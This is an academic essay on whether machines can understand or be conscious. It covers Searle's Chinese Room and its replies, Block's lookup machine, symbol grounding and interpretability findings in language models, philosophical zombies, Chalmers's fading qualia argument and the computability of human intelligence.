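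Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states, and that its program explains how people understand. He did not object to weak AI, the use of computers as a tool for studying the mind. Strong AI, as he defined it, could be false even if a machine outperformed everyone at everything.

### The room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and can identify the characters only by their shapes. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with English instructions for matching symbols across the batches and for passing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he passes back answers. Eventually his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

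The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. Both sets of answers look equally good to them, but he understands only the English stories and has no idea that the Chinese ones are about hamburgers. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, Searle concludes that running the program doesn't make a computer understand either.

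In 1984 he restated the argument in general terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives it in roughly this form:

1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have semantic contents.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor suffice for them.

Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what they mean. A person can follow the rule "when you see this shape, write that one" without knowing what either shape means. The Chinese Room is supposed to establish the third premise, that syntax alone is not enough for semantics.

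Searle denied only that running a program is enough for understanding. He thought machines can think, because brains are machines that do. He also thought an artificial brain with real neurons could think, and perhaps one with a different chemistry.

Critics have attacked the first premise because a running computer is more than syntax. When a computer runs a program, one voltage causes another, which doesn't happen when the program is only printed on paper. David Chalmers parodies the argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. Searle can answer that the same program could run on silicon, on water pipes or in a man's head, so the physical powers specific to any one of these aren't part of the program. But all of them share a pattern of causes and effects. According to functionalism,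 the view that mental states are defined by what they do and not by what they are made of, the right pattern is enough for understanding. The three premises don't refute functionalism, so Searle has to rely on the Chinese Room thought experiment to refute it.

### Whether something other than the man understands

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. He is only one part of that system, along with the rulebook, the stored symbols and his notes. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rulebook and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either.

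Part of a person can do things that the person can't, so the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that nothing in him understands it. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that modules in our brains solve equations to let us catch a ball, though few of us could solve those equations ourselves. Memorizing the rules might likewise set up a process in the man's head that understands Chinese, even though he doesn't.

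Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, agrees that the man's failure to understand Chinese does not show that the system fails to understand it. But he thinks Searle has still set the task of explaining how a system can understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not. The systems reply only identifies what is supposed to understand. People understand Chinese although no single neuron does, so the task is not hopeless, but with people we already know there is an explanation to find.

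Searle also objects that the systems reply would attribute understanding to too many things. At some level of description his stomach processes information, and he sees no principled reason to say that the Chinese system understands and the stomach does not. An obvious difference is that only the system answers questions about hamburgers. Searle would reply that this assumes good answers are a sign of understanding, which is the point in dispute. He is right, but his own answer to the systems reply assumes that if the man does not understand something, no process inside him does either, which his critics dispute.

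The virtual mind reply holds that running the program might create a new mind, distinct from both the man and the physical system. The philosopher David Cole supports it by imagining that people outside ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't describe Searle. The program might even answer in both Chinese and Korean as two characters, each of whom denies knowing the other's language. If a mind in the room understands these questions, it is not Searle's, so we can't learn anything about that mind from his ignorance of Chinese. Even Maudlin, who has doubts about language models, argued in 1989 that Searle had not ruled this out.

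Searle came closest to answering the virtual mind reply when he discussed the idea that the man contains two subsystems, one for each language. He said the English subsystem knows the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But this describes the Chinese subsystem as it seems to the man, and according to the reply, how things seem to him doesn't matter. Still, Cole's examples don't show that a second mind exists. A novelist can write two characters who differ in height and language, and nobody thinks either character understands anything. The reply weakens Searle's evidence that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but it doesn't provide evidence that something does.

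### Giving the computer a body or a simulated brain

Other critics accept that the room doesn't understand and propose a different machine. According to the robot reply, a computer could understand if it controlled a robot with cameras and limbs, because it could then connect the word "hamburger" to hamburgers. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some that he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and only has more symbols to match.

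The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong kind of connection between a computer and the world, and that other kinds might work. This is fair, though Fodor conceded that nobody knew what the right kind was. Searle also points out that accepting the robot reply means giving up strong AI as he defined it, because the reply makes understanding depend on something besides the program. Tim Crane, who defended a version of the reply, accepted this. So Searle could be right that running a program is not enough for understanding, and it would still be an open question whether a computer that sees and acts could understand.

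The brain simulator reply proposes a program that copies every firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story. Searle imagines the man running this program with water pipes, opening and closing valves that correspond to her synapses until the right answers come out. Searle thinks it is obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to produce meaning.

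The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this argument now rests on the intuition that waterworks don't understand things, and no longer on Searle's own failure to understand. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland give a reason to distrust such intuitions. Suppose someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The conclusion is wrong, because a hand moves a magnet far too slowly to produce visible light. A man working valves would also be far slower than a brain, which may be why it is hard to imagine that his work could produce thought. The comparison shows that the intuition could be mistaken, but physicists can reject the conclusion about light because they have a well-tested theory of it, and nobody has a comparable theory of understanding.

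### How we know that other people understand

The other minds reply is that we judge whether other people understand by how they behave, so consistency seems to require the same judgment of a computer that behaves equally well. Searle thought this missed the point, because he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out whether they do.

The distinction is sound, but people judging a machine still need to know what counts as evidence. Searle accepted that if a robot behaved just like a person, he would find it irresistible to credit it with understanding, until he learned that a formal program explained its behaviour. He thought we credit dogs and apes with mental states because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour and because they are made of much the same stuff as we are. This resembles Maudlin's point that the same behaviour can be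 weaker evidence when it comes from an unfamiliar source. Neither argument helps much with an alien that converses well but has unfamiliar biology. Searle called it an empirical question whether Martians with different brains could understand, but it is hard to see how anyone would answer it if good conversation doesn't count as evidence.

### A machine that looks up its answers

The look-up table that Maudlin used against Chen and colleagues goes back at least to the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block argued that the ability to give sensible replies to anything anyone might say isn't enough for intelligence, and he described a machine that has this ability but plainly isn't intelligent.

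The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing all those in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After each reply from the judge, the machine keeps only the conversations that match everything so far and picks again. It can respond sensibly for an hour whatever the judge types, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever remark it makes.

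Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but once we learn his method we no longer think they show that he is good at chess. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced.

Block's conclusion is more modest than Searle's, because it rules out one kind of process and leaves room for many others, including some that a computer could run. Block says that if people build a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence will belong to the machine rather than to them, just as a child's intelligence doesn't belong to its parents. He also says it would be chauvinistic to deny that Martians are intelligent merely because they process information differently from us.

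*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. But Block stipulates that the machine's replies are sensible throughout the hour, so any failure that revealed a lack of intelligence would have to come later, when the list runs out.

### Choi's answer: what a finite rulebook must contain

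Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that if Searle's rulebook can answer any arithmetic question in Chinese, it must contain a general procedure, such as the rules for multiplying digit by digit and carrying. A table of answers would need infinitely many entries, because there are infinitely many numbers, and a physical book has finitely many pages. Choi thinks the rulebook would also need general procedures for questions about geography, history and anything else that people can combine in endless new ways.

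He turns this into a measure that he calls intelligence density:

$$\mathcal{I}(S)=\frac{\log_2 N(S)}{C(S)}.$$

Choi says that a system memorizes if its description has to grow along with the number of outputs it can produce, and that it knows a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of outputs grows without limit. The description's length, $C(S)$, is the number of bits needed to describe system $S$ in full, including its program and stored data. The number of outputs, $N(S)$, counts only independent outputs, meaning outputs that don't help anyone predict one another.

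Block's machine could be built to cover conversations of 100 words in a language with 10,000 words. Each of the 100 positions can hold any of the 10,000 words, so there are $10{,}000^{100}=10^{400}$ possible conversations. If the machine stores a 100-word reply to each, the table takes about $10^{403}$ bits, because specifying a word takes about 13.3 bits and a reply therefore takes about 1,330. The base-2 logarithm of the number of conversations is also about 1,330, and dividing it by the size of the table in bits gives a density of about $10^{-400}$.

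The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms, so every atom would have to store about $10^{323}$ bits. Most of the $10^{400}$ word strings are nonsense, and Block's machine needs only the sensible ones. But even if only one string in $10^{200}$ made sense, there would still be $10^{200}$ entries, far more than the number of atoms.

By comparison, Choi estimates that the multiplication procedure taught in schools takes about 800 bits, mostly for the table of single-digit products. There are $10^{2n}$ pairs of $n$-digit numbers, which gives a density of about $6.6n/800$. The density is about 0.08 for ten-digit numbers and 8 for thousand-digit numbers, and it keeps rising with $n$ because the same 800 bits cover every case.

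Choi's calculation shows that no actual system can hold open-ended conversations by looking up whole replies. Someone who talks to a real machine at length and gets sensible answers can therefore rule out lookup, though not every other explanation that doesn't involve intelligence. The calculation doesn't refute Block, whose argument, like Maudlin's, only requires such a machine to be possible in principle.

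The argument is weaker against Searle, because he never supposed that his rulebook was a table. He describes rules, and he can accept that some are general. A man who multiplied in Chinese numerals by following Choi's 800 bits of rules might never realize that he was multiplying. Choi replies that meaning within a domain is just the right choice and ordering of operations to produce correct outputs. If so, syntax is enough for semantics, and Searle's third premise is false. But anyone who thinks that the man lacks understanding will reject that account of meaning.

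Choi limits his claim to domains where somebody can specify which outputs are correct, either exactly, as in arithmetic, or through a competent judge, as in translation. There must also be a principled way to count independent outputs, so that paraphrases don't inflate the total, and correctness must not depend on conscious experience. For matters of taste, his results hold only relative to a particular set of judges. He also separates knowing from understanding, which he associates with acquiring and changing procedures and leaves for later work. The density formula does not measure correctness, so a procedure that consistently multiplied wrongly could score as high as the right one.

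### Symbol grounding and language models

Schank's team wrote their scripts by hand, whereas nobody writes the rules that a language model follows. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) explains that a model represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers learned during training. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, and the model adjusts these to the surrounding text, so that "play" is represented differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play". This is all still arithmetic, and given enough time a person could do it by hand without knowing what the text was about. Searle's argument therefore applies to language models as much as it did to Schank's programs.

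In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad recast Searle's challenge as the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese would find that every definition led to more symbols they didn't understand. Harnad concluded that some symbols have to connect to something outside language, such as what a person sees and does.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, summarized in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to impersonate one of the islanders. It manages small talk but fails when the other islander asks for help fending off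 a bear, because it has never had contact with the things the words refer to. Bender and Koller conclude that no system trained only on the form of language can learn meaning, however large it becomes.

Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predict a failure that other people could observe. Their octopus fails partly because it has seen so few messages, and none about bears. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about bears and can give sensible advice about them. This counts against the prediction, but someone could still argue that the model doesn't understand the advice.

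Other replies question whether meaning requires direct contact with the world. Few people have perceived anything that corresponds to "justice" or "prime number", and on one theory such words get their meaning mainly from their relations to other words, which a model can learn from text. People can also refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community that uses the name. A model trained on that community's writing may be able to refer to the galaxy in the same way. It is less clear that either reply works for "red" or "headache". In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

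Choi points out that someone who has seen a dog and someone who has only read about dogs can write the same sentence, "the dog barked". He infers that grounding can't be part of what a text means. He may be right about texts, but Harnad's problem is about the person or machine that produces them.

### What models represent internally

Asking a model whether it understands doesn't show whether it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT answered in 2024 that it understood English words, then agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. Its training text contains both opinions. Researchers can learn more by examining what happens inside a model.

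The best-known experiment used a small network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its training data consisted of lists of moves, without the rules or any picture of the board. Researchers could read the position of every piece from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to change a piece, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it had built something that worked like a board and used it to make predictions.

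Van Duijn and colleagues also describe a 2025 study of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Before starting the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model activated representations of possible rhyme words. When researchers suppressed the planned word or inserted another, the second line changed to fit. The model was therefore planning part of the line in advance.

Other results from 2025 give less support to the idea that models understand. One study found that language models did arithmetic with many narrow rules, each suited to a particular pattern of numbers. These rules are neither a table of answers nor the general procedure one would expect from Choi's argument, although he classes language models among the systems that know. In another study, models trained on the orbits of planets predicted the paths accurately, but the laws of force that researchers extracted from them,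 unlike Newton's, did not carry over to new problems. In a third, models correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to apply it, in ways that no person who could define it would.

These findings are compatible, because the quality of an internal model seems to depend on what the training data cover. An Othello network trained on random games passed tests of whether its internal model of the game was coherent, while one trained on championship games failed. Good players reach only a small part of the positions the rules allow, just as people write about only a small part of the world. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that language models mostly have world models in a weak sense, meaning that researchers can read facts about the world from the models' internal activity. Language models less often have a single coherent model that carries over to new situations.

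Many current systems also process images, run code and use other software, which partly meets the robot reply's requirement. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback on its use of the word "delete". But the feedback reaches the model mostly as text, and van Duijn and colleagues know of no test of whether acting in this way changes a model's representations. Images have helped less than one might expect. Models that process them have struggled with relations as simple as "left of" and "under", and a 2026 study found that many of these models' known problems persisted.

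Searle could accept all these results and still call the Othello network's internal board more syntax. He held that a computer's states mean something only to the people who program and use it. The experiment gives some reason to doubt this claim, because the network's internal board guided its moves before any researcher had interpreted it. Searle rejected theories that explain meaning by causal connections, but under those theories a state that plays this role is at least a candidate for having meaning.

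### What follows for definitions

Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument sets no limit on what a machine can do or how well it can score in a test. If the room worked fast enough, it could outperform people at most economically valuable work, get full marks in Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains and earn high rewards in Legg and Hutter's environments without understanding a word. Anyone who defines AGI by performance can therefore accept Searle's conclusion without changing their definition.

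The argument does matter to people who infer understanding from performance, as Legg and Hutter do when they say that an agent needs understanding to succeed in many environments, and as Chen and colleagues do when they treat understanding as the best explanation of good answers. It also matters to anyone who wants to require understanding for AGI. They have to say what they mean by understanding. If they mean using words and ideas correctly in new situations, better tests of performance will measure it. If they mean having a coherent internal model that guides behaviour, researchers can look for one, as they did with Othello.

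Müller recommends working on what he calls the easy problem of symbol grounding, explaining and reproducing the behaviour and function of meaning in machines. The hard problem is how anything physical comes to mean something. He thinks solving it would involve explaining consciousness, because the experience of understanding is part of what people call understanding. Searle came to a similar view. By 2010 he was saying that the Chinese Room shows that running a program is not enough for consciousness, although the 1980 argument does not directly support that. If understanding requires consciousness, a definition of AGI that requires understanding also requires consciousness, which no test described so far measures.

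## Philosophical zombies: whether intelligence requires experience

A philosophical zombie is an imagined being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Its brain works exactly as the person's does, so it argues, tells jokes and complains of headaches in the same way, but there is nothing it is like to be a zombie. Philosophers call experience in this sense phenomenal consciousness. Few of them, if any, think zombies exist, but they argue about whether zombies are possible, because the answer bears on what consciousness is and on whether anything could be intelligent without it.

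People also use the word for a machine that acts like a person and feels nothing. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024), for example, imagines a "zombie chatbot" that excels at every language task, seemingly without experience. This is not a zombie in the strict sense, because a computer is physically very unlike a person. There are three different ways to duplicate someone:

- A **physical duplicate** matches the person in every physical detail.
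- A **functional duplicate** has parts that affect one another in the same pattern as the parts of the person's brain, whatever they are made of.
- A **behavioural duplicate** only has to act in the same way. Block's look-up machine is one, for an hour of typed conversation.

Physicalists, who hold that everything is physical, can often accept that a behavioural or functional duplicate might lack experience. A physical duplicate without experience would be a much bigger problem for them.

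### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers made the most systematic use of zombies against physicalism in 1996. The argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* discusses in detail, goes roughly as follows:

1. We can conceive of zombies.
2. If we can conceive of something, it is possible.
3. So zombies are possible.
4. If the physical facts settled all the facts about consciousness, zombies would be impossible.
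5. Therefore the physical facts do not settle the facts about consciousness.

In the zombie argument, something counts as conceivable only if nobody could rule it out by reasoning alone, however well they reasoned. Someone who knows what a circle is but knows little mathematics may see nothing wrong with the idea that pi is a ratio of two whole numbers, but the idea fails this test because a mathematical proof rules it out.

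"Possible" has a broad meaning here. Chalmers can accept that, given the actual laws of nature, every physical duplicate of a conscious person would be conscious. He claims that the laws could have been different. The philosopher Saul Kripke asked whether God, after creating all the physical things, would have had to do anything more to make some of them conscious, and a physicalist has to say no.

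Chalmers finds no contradiction in the description of a zombie, but he grants that he could be missing one, so he supports his argument with another case. In this case, tiny people with phones take over the work of your neurons, each passing on the signals that one neuron would have passed on. Chalmers only needs it to be an open question whether this system would have experience. He sees no reason why the question should be open for tiny people but closed for neurons doing the same work.

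### Whether zombies are conceivable

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that people who claim to conceive of zombies have not imagined them thoroughly enough. In his view, consciousness is "a huge complex of many different informational capacities", such as noticing, remembering and reporting. A zombie has all of these, because its brain does everything a person's does, so it would be conscious. This argument depends on Dennett's account of consciousness, which Chalmers rejects, so the dispute about zombies becomes a dispute about functionalism.

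Robert Kirk's reply doesn't assume functionalism. Kirk argued in 1974 that zombies were possible, but later tried to show that the idea is incoherent. Sepetyi, in *Robert Kirk's Attempted Intellectual Filicide*, compares this reversal to killing one's own child. In a zombie world, physical causes account for everything anybody does. If adding experiences to that world would make it like ours, the experiences would have no effects, because the physical causes were already enough. But people attend to their experiences, remember them and compare them, and these are processes in which one change causes another. Experiences without effects couldn't take part in these processes, so the brain would have to carry them out unaffected by the experiences. Kirk concludes that the zombie story requires us to have access to our experiences but also makes that access impossible.

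Chalmers answers that we know our experiences by having them, a relation he calls acquaintance, and that they need not cause anything for us to know them. His zombie twin would write the same books about consciousness, for the same physical reasons. Yet Chalmers says that his own beliefs about his experiences are justified, unlike his twin's, even if his experiences do nothing to explain why he holds those beliefs. Anyone who thinks that we can know only about things that affect us will find this hard to accept.

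### Whether what is conceivable is possible

Many physicalists grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. They compare consciousness with water. Nobody could have worked out by reasoning alone that water is H2O, but since it is, nothing without H2O could be water. Likewise, if pain is a certain state of the brain, scientists will have to discover that, but a being in that state without pain is impossible, however easily we can imagine one.

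Chalmers replies that people who imagine water without H2O are imagining something possible, such as a world whose lakes contain some other clear, drinkable liquid, but wrongly describing it as water. It is harder to say that someone who imagines a zombie has made a similar mistake, because whatever feels like pain is pain. He concludes that either the zombie argument works or Russellian monism is true. Russellian monism holds that physics describes only what matter does, and that the underlying nature of matter, which physics leaves out, includes experience or its ingredients. On this view, a being that matched us only in what physics describes could be a zombie, but a complete duplicate could not. Many physicalists would reject this view too.

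Some physicalists think zombies are impossible and try to explain why they seem possible. Brian Loar argued that we have two ways of thinking about one brain state, by recognizing it when we are in it and by describing it scientifically. The two are so different that no reasoning connects them, but they can still be about the same state. Chalmers asks whether a physical duplicate could conceivably lack whatever feature of our minds this explanation relies on. If so, he argues, physics doesn't explain that feature. If not, zombies have it too, so it can't explain how our situation differs from theirs.

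Keith Frankish uses the argument's own method against it. He describes "anti-zombies", duplicates of us whose purely physical properties make them conscious. These also seem conceivable, so by the second premise they are possible. But zombies and anti-zombies can't both be possible, because they have the same physical properties, and those properties either are enough for consciousness or aren't. Chalmers's best answer is that anti-zombies are not conceivable. Dennett made the same objection to zombies, saying that Chalmers only thinks he can conceive of them.

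In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. Of the roughly 1,600 who answered the question about zombies, 36.5% thought them conceivable but not possible, 24% thought them possible and 16% thought them inconceivable. Most of the rest preferred some other answer. About three in five therefore accepted the first premise, that zombies are conceivable, but most of those rejected the conclusion.

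### Why the argument does not count against machines

If the zombie argument is sound, the physical facts about a silicon chip don't logically guarantee experience. But the same is true of a brain, and people are conscious, so the lack of a logical guarantee isn't evidence that machines lack experience. The laws of nature might link experience to living cells, as Searle's view suggests, or to a pattern of cause and effect that a chip could also have.

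A person can also hold that human zombies are impossible but AI zombies are possible. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) sets out one such view, a form of idealism in which consciousness is the only fundamental cause. On this view, an AI could copy everything a person does and have no inner life, because it lacks the self-maintaining boundary of a living thing. A functionalist would say that an AI that duplicated a person's functions must be conscious.

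Chalmers himself thinks that a silicon system with a brain's organization would be conscious. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995), he begins by supposing the opposite, that a silicon system called Robot could be your functional duplicate, down to the level of single neurons, and have no qualia (the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks). Now imagine that surgeons gradually turn you into Robot by replacing your neurons with chips, one at a time. Each chip responds to every signal just as its neuron did, so your behaviour never changes.

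In Chalmers's thought experiment, you are at a basketball game while your neurons are replaced one at a time. At the start, you vividly experience the bright red and yellow uniforms, the roar of the crowd and a headache. By assumption, you experience nothing at the end. Your experiences might vanish all at once, in which case replacing a single neuron would end them all. Chalmers knows of no other law of nature with such a jump.

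Your experiences might instead fade gradually as chips replace your neurons. Chalmers uses the name Joe for someone halfway through this process. Joe might see pale pink, hear a distant rumble and feel only the mildest twinge. But he says and believes that the uniforms are bright red and his head is throbbing, because his brain is organized just as yours was. Joe is thoughtful and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds this very implausible too. The remaining possibility is that Joe's experiences don't fade, in which case the experiences of Robot, whose neurons have all been replaced, don't fade either.

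Searle suggested that someone in Joe's position might realize he was going blind and try to shout, only to hear his own voice say calmly that he saw a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could produce this new belief, because the remaining neurons work just as they did before and the chips do what the neurons they replaced did.

This argument is compatible with the zombie argument, because Chalmers thinks an unconscious Robot involves no contradiction but is almost certainly ruled out by the laws of our world. The conclusion also extends to a version of the Chinese Room in which little people replace the neurons, then gradually take over one another's jobs, leaving written notes, until one person does all the work. Chalmers thinks the whole system would have experiences, separate from those of the person inside. But the argument covers only systems that share the brain's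 detailed organization. Language models don't, so it gives no direct reason to think that they are or aren't conscious.

### Objections to the replacement argument

*How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) proposes a third way for Joe's experiences to end. Suppose that consciousness is a pattern of activity in brain tissue, just as water is H2O and not any liquid that behaves like it. Partway through the replacement, it is indeterminate whether the mixture of cells and chips still counts as a brain, just as it can be indeterminate whether some grains of sand make a heap. So it is also indeterminate whether Joe still has his original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other experience. There is no neuron whose replacement definitely ends his experience, and no stage at which he is definitely conscious and mistaken about what he experiences.

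This requires consciousness to have borderline cases, which many philosophers, including Chalmers and Searle, cannot accept. It also requires each experience to be a single brain-wide pattern. If colour depended on one small region, replacing that region could leave Joe definitely conscious but wrong about colours. In a 2024 working paper of the same title, Mogensen called this second assumption the reply's greatest weakness.

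Other critics deny that Joe's mistake is so implausible. In a companion argument, Chalmers imagines a switch that moves a person between a neural circuit and a silicon copy, so that an apple looks red, then blue, and the person never notices. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, finds nothing absurd in this if the front of the brain receives the same input either way. The same could be true of Joe. Our evidence that rational people are roughly right about their experiences comes from people with ordinary brains, and it may not extend to someone whose brain is half silicon.

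Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao have argued that perhaps no chip could do everything a neuron does. If so, Chalmers's principle could be true without applying to any silicon system.

### Definitions that leave experience out

If zombies are possible, a zombie would meet every definition of intelligence that refers only to performance or function, as long as its human twin did. Such a definition can be complete and still leave open whether a system has experiences. Arguments about the risks of AI can also leave this open, since they concern what a system does.

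If zombies are impossible, then an exact physical duplicate of a conscious person must be conscious, but a machine might still solve the same problems in a very different way and experience nothing. Functionalism also allows this, because two systems can produce the same answers through different internal processes.

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a program that solves calculus problems better than most people but that few would call conscious. This shows that a narrow skill doesn't need experience, but general intelligence might still need it. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) connects general intelligence only with what Block calls access consciousness, which a system has when information is available to it for reasoning and guiding action. It leaves phenomenal consciousness aside.

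Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2025), in *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness*, argue that experience was necessary for higher reasoning in animals, but only because evolution had left them with automatic nervous reactions. Engineers can design machines without such reactions, so they could make machines arbitrarily intelligent without experience. If this is correct, it removes one reason to expect experience in intelligent machines, though there may be others.

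### The view that intelligence needs experience

In *Why Is Anything Conscious?*, Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024) argue that nothing could reason and report as people do without phenomenal consciousness. They start from the fact that some states are good for an organism and others are bad. Natural selection makes organisms attracted to the good states and repelled by the bad ones, and organisms learn to sort what they sense accordingly. An organism that moves must also distinguish the changes it caused from those it didn't, as a housefly must distinguish its own motion from motion around it. Bennett and colleagues call this ability a first-order self, and say that having one is what it is like to be that organism.

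A second-order self is a model of how others see you. A raven that pretends to hide food in one place while a rival watches, and later moves it, seems to have one. Bennett and colleagues argue that meaningful communication requires a second-order self, because a speaker has to anticipate what a listener will think the speaker intends. They conclude that zombies are impossible, because human-level reasoning and report require a second-order self, which requires a first-order self and so experience.

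The argument is weakest in its housefly example. A robot vacuum cleaner can also distinguish its own motion from that of a passing cat, and this ability could be useful without feeling like anything. Bennett and colleagues would answer that nothing is good or bad for the vacuum cleaner, since it isn't trying to stay alive. They think that symbols in a computer have meaning only for us, because we have separated them from the needs that gave rise to symbols. On that view, a machine could outperform people at every task without reasoning or reporting in their sense. Their argument is about a particular kind of mind, and one can accept it and still define intelligence by performance.

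Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, take a position between the two in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026). They treat intelligence and consciousness as independent in principle, but find that many features that theories associate with consciousness would also make a system more generally intelligent. These features include models of oneself and the world, and the ability to monitor one's own thinking. One piece of evidence is that language models develop a core of components during training that carry information jointly. Removing this core harms performance far more than removing a similar number of other components. The human brain has a comparable core, which stops integrating information properly under anaesthesia.

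How strongly this supports consciousness in language models depends on one's theory. Chandaria and colleagues built a statistical model with 37 indicators at five levels, from outward behaviour to an organism's dealings with its environment. They used it to calculate illustrative probabilities of consciousness, with invented data for the fly:

| System | Equal weight on all levels | Most weight on behaviour and computation | Most weight on the living body and its environment |
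|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Fly | 0.913 | 0.841 | 0.976 |
| Language model, optimist's reading | 0.397 | 0.793 | 0.099 |
| Language model, sceptic's reading | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.001 |

These figures show where people disagree, but they are not measurements. With the same evidence, the optimist's figure varies eightfold depending on which level matters most. In the 2020 survey, 3% of the philosophers who answered thought some AI systems of the time were conscious, and 39% thought some future ones would be. *Digital Minds in 2025* describes a more recent survey in which most experts gave at least a 4.5% probability to conscious AI existing in 2025.

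The overlap between intelligence and consciousness may be partly an illusion. Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge that the indicators of consciousness may detect intelligence instead, because researchers developed their theories of consciousness mainly by studying humans and other mammals, which are both conscious and fairly intelligent. If some simple animals have experiences without any model of themselves, many of the indicators would miss them, and a very capable machine with no experiences could score higher than those animals.

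## Whether human intelligence is computable

A zombie chatbot is possible only if a program could do everything a human mind does. The Dartmouth group made a similar conjecture in 1955. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have used a theorem of mathematical logic to argue that no program could do everything a human mind does.

### Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

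In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that calculates by following rules. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table specifies what to write in the square, which way to move and which state to enter next. To add one to a binary number, for example, the machine starts at the right-hand digit. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves one square left. If it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. These steps turn 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve).

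Turing showed that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape contains the other machine's table of rules. Ordinary computers are universal machines with limited memory. A Turing machine could therefore do whatever a language model does on such a computer, even though nobody wrote rules for the model's answers. The model's random choices make no important difference, because a Turing machine could compute every answer the model might give and its probability.

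According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything that a person could calculate by following fixed rules with unlimited time and paper. The logician Alonzo Church published an equivalent definition of computability in the same year as Turing, and later definitions covered the same calculations. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "following fixed rules" is an informal idea. In Carnap's terms, the Turing machine is an unusually successful explication of that idea. No Turing machine can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, which is one reason why nobody can compute an agent's universal intelligence.

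The Church–Turing thesis covers people following rules, and a mathematician looking for a new proof may not be following any. One can therefore accept the thesis and still deny that the mind is computable. People who think the mind is computable often rely on the further claim that a computer could simulate the physics of a brain as accurately as necessary. The known laws of physics seem to allow this, but Penrose thinks those laws are incomplete.

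### Behaviour, minds and feasibility

"Human intelligence is computable" can mean that a computer with enough time and memory could behave as a person does. A further claim is that running a program that did this would produce a mind. Searle argues against this second claim with his Chinese Room, which assumes that the program behaves perfectly.

Human intelligence could be computable in principle but infeasible to compute in practice. For example, a program that plays perfect chess is easy to describe, because it only has to follow every possible line of play to the end. But chess has more than $10^{40}$ possible positions, so no computer could finish the search.

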